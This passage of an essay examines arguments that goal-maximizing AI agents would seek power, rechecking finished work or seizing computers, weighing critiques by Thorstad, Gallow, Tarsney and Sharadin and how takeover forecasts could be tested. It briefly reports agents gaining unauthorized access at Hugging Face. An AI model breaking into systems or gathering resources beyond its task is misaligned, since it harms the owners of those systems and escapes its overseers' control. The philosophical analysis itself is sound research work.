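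Limited ability was never a good explanation for why agents don't rerun a passing test. It better explains why they don't seize computers to check finished work, but the break-in at Hugging Face made that explanation less convincing by showing that some agents can gain unauthorized access.

### What would count against each position?

| Position | What it leads us to expect | What would count against it |
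|---|---|---|
| The argument applies only to maximizers | Nothing about agents that aren't maximizers | An agent that independent evidence shows to be a maximizer with free, useful checks, and that stops anyway |
| The argument was a forecast, and it is failing | More capable agents go on stopping promptly | Newer agents that check finished work more and more, or gather resources to do so, without being told to |
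| The stopping will fade | More steps after success as ability and training tasks grow | Several generations of long-running agents that still stop promptly when checks are free |

The word "independent" in the first row matters because if stopping were the only evidence that an agent isn't a maximizer, no agent could ever be a counterexample. Researchers would have to identify the maximizer some other way, for instance by showing that it adjusts its checking to the penalty for each check and to the stakes, and then remove the penalty. If the agent still stopped, the arithmetic would still be correct, but maximizing would look like a poor model of an agent that had seemed to fit it well.

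People who expect future models to stop less readily when a task is done need to say when they expect this to happen, so that their prediction can be tested. They could predict, for example, that agents trained on month-long tasks will recheck finished work more than agents trained on day-long ones. A prediction about "sufficiently advanced agents" can't be shown false at any particular date, because the agents that exist by then may not be advanced enough.

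A date is harder to give if the change comes suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can test our methods only before an AI could defeat humanity, although the methods have to work afterward. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between the two periods is so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut off but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to go through a similar stage. If they are right, milder forms of making sure should appear first. For example, an agent might rent one spare computer to confirm a repair long before any agent could take over a data center.

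We can therefore test the gradual version of the forecast now, and the evidence so far counts against it. The sudden version may still be true, but we can't test it until it is too late to act on the result, so the case for it has to rest on argument.

### From useful to catastrophic

Several philosophers have examined that argument and found gaps that would be there even if language models didn't exist. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

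- Power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad's key step is to deny that each claim leads to the next, and only the last claim supports the fear of catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Likewise, even if another check would help, the agent may not run it, and an agent that does run it may not take over computers to run more.

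The strongest reply is that Thorstad's restraint comes from his other values, and we can't assume an AI has them. Thorstad offers some evidence that it might. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. But this shows only how a model answers a hypothetical question. The agents that attacked Hugging Face probably could also have explained why breaking into a company is wrong. Thorstad could fairly answer that their attack fell far short of disempowering humanity.

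### Counting goals

Some researchers have tried to close the gap with theorems. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues analyzed an agent that can either enter one of two rooms, where it will have further choices, or shut down and have none. They proved that across every way of reshuffling the rewards among the states, entering a room is the best choice at least as often as shutting down. Krakovna and Kramar's count of the goals that fit an agent's training is a similar kind of result.

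Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. If an agent values being shut down at 3 and nothing else above 2, it will shut down. Swapping that 3 with the 1 it assigns to another outcome would give an agent that doesn't shut down, but that is a different agent. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) gives a plainer example. You could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Under most reshufflings of the true moral values, helping her is not the best option, but this gives us no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to hurt her.

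He also shows that the count is easy to reverse. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either this works, and we have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being shut down, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behavior.

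Krakovna and Kramar's version contains the best answer to the charge about reshuffling, because training might have produced its reshuffled goals. But counting those goals can't settle how often training would produce them. Developers reward coding agents for finishing, so we can infer little about what those agents want from the number of conceivable goals that favor carrying on.

### An agent with random desires

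Gallow grants the defenders more than Thorstad does. He supposes that we know nothing about what his superintelligent agent Sia wants, and treats her desires as a random draw that favors no outcome over any other. He finds that she is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With more options or a series of choices, he finds only three biases: toward leaving less to chance, keeping her current desires and having more choices later. He finds no general bias toward gaining resources or staying alive.

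A preference for options that leave more choices later can even work against survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and she faces the same choice again each time she survives. Many plans begin with roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so if her desires are random, they will usually favor playing.

The same bias favors carrying on with a task. Suppose an agent can stop now or after any of nine further steps, and all ten plans leave the same amount to chance. If its desires are random in Gallow's sense, each plan is equally likely to be the best, so the agent continues nine times in ten. Coding agents don't behave like this after a repair, which suggests that their goals are not a random draw. Gallow calls it a fair concern that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary,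 though he sets the concern aside. In a reply to readers of a draft, he identified his probability distribution over desires as the part to challenge and asked critics to suggest a better one.

Tarsney's reply is the strongest. Gallow lets Sia care about the act as well as its result, so she might dislike interrupting her calculation of pi to gather resources. Tarsney's agent, by contrast, cares only about final outcomes, which it can often reach by more than one route. If one position lets it reach every outcome that another does, and more, then that position is at least as good, whatever the agent wants. Staying alive usually puts the agent in such a position, because it can do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by dying. Free information does too, since the agent can always ignore it.

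Tarsney acknowledges that this has limited application, because few real options offer everything their alternatives do. Otherwise, it can be unclear which option gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest at about 8% each. An agent that is satisfied with nine of the ten outcomes prefers the first option, because it guarantees success and the second gives only a 92% chance. An agent that is satisfied with only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%.

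Tarsney thinks the theory predicts much more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximizers would want such power, unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a lot to try for it. An agent that has just fixed a test already has very good prospects. His result therefore gives more reason to worry about a powerful agent with a large unfinished goal than about one that has finished a small job.

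### Rather than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin accepts that an agent has some reason to do whatever promotes its goals. He questions whether acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal, as Bostrom's argument requires. He says that on the best probability-based account of promotion, an action promotes a goal only compared with another action, by making success more likely than that other action would.

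His example is a job applicant called Artie, who will get the job if he writes to the department chair or the dean but lose it if he writes to the college president. Writing to the chair promotes Artie's goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean. So the claim that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete until someone says what the agent would otherwise do.

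Sharadin's question of what alternative an action is compared with is easy to answer for rechecking, because the classical argument already compares rechecking with stopping. The question is harder to answer for acquiring resources. If a colleague's review would catch as many faults as a thousand rented machines, then renting the machines rather than asking the colleague does not promote the agent's goal. A defender can reply that the agent could ask the colleague first and rent the machines afterward, in which case the alternative to renting them is again stopping.

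Sharadin also suspects that any such reasons are very weak. Most agents wouldn't act on them, because almost anything else they cared about would outweigh them. But a maximizer that has finished its only job cares about nothing else, so even a very weak reason would be enough to keep it going.
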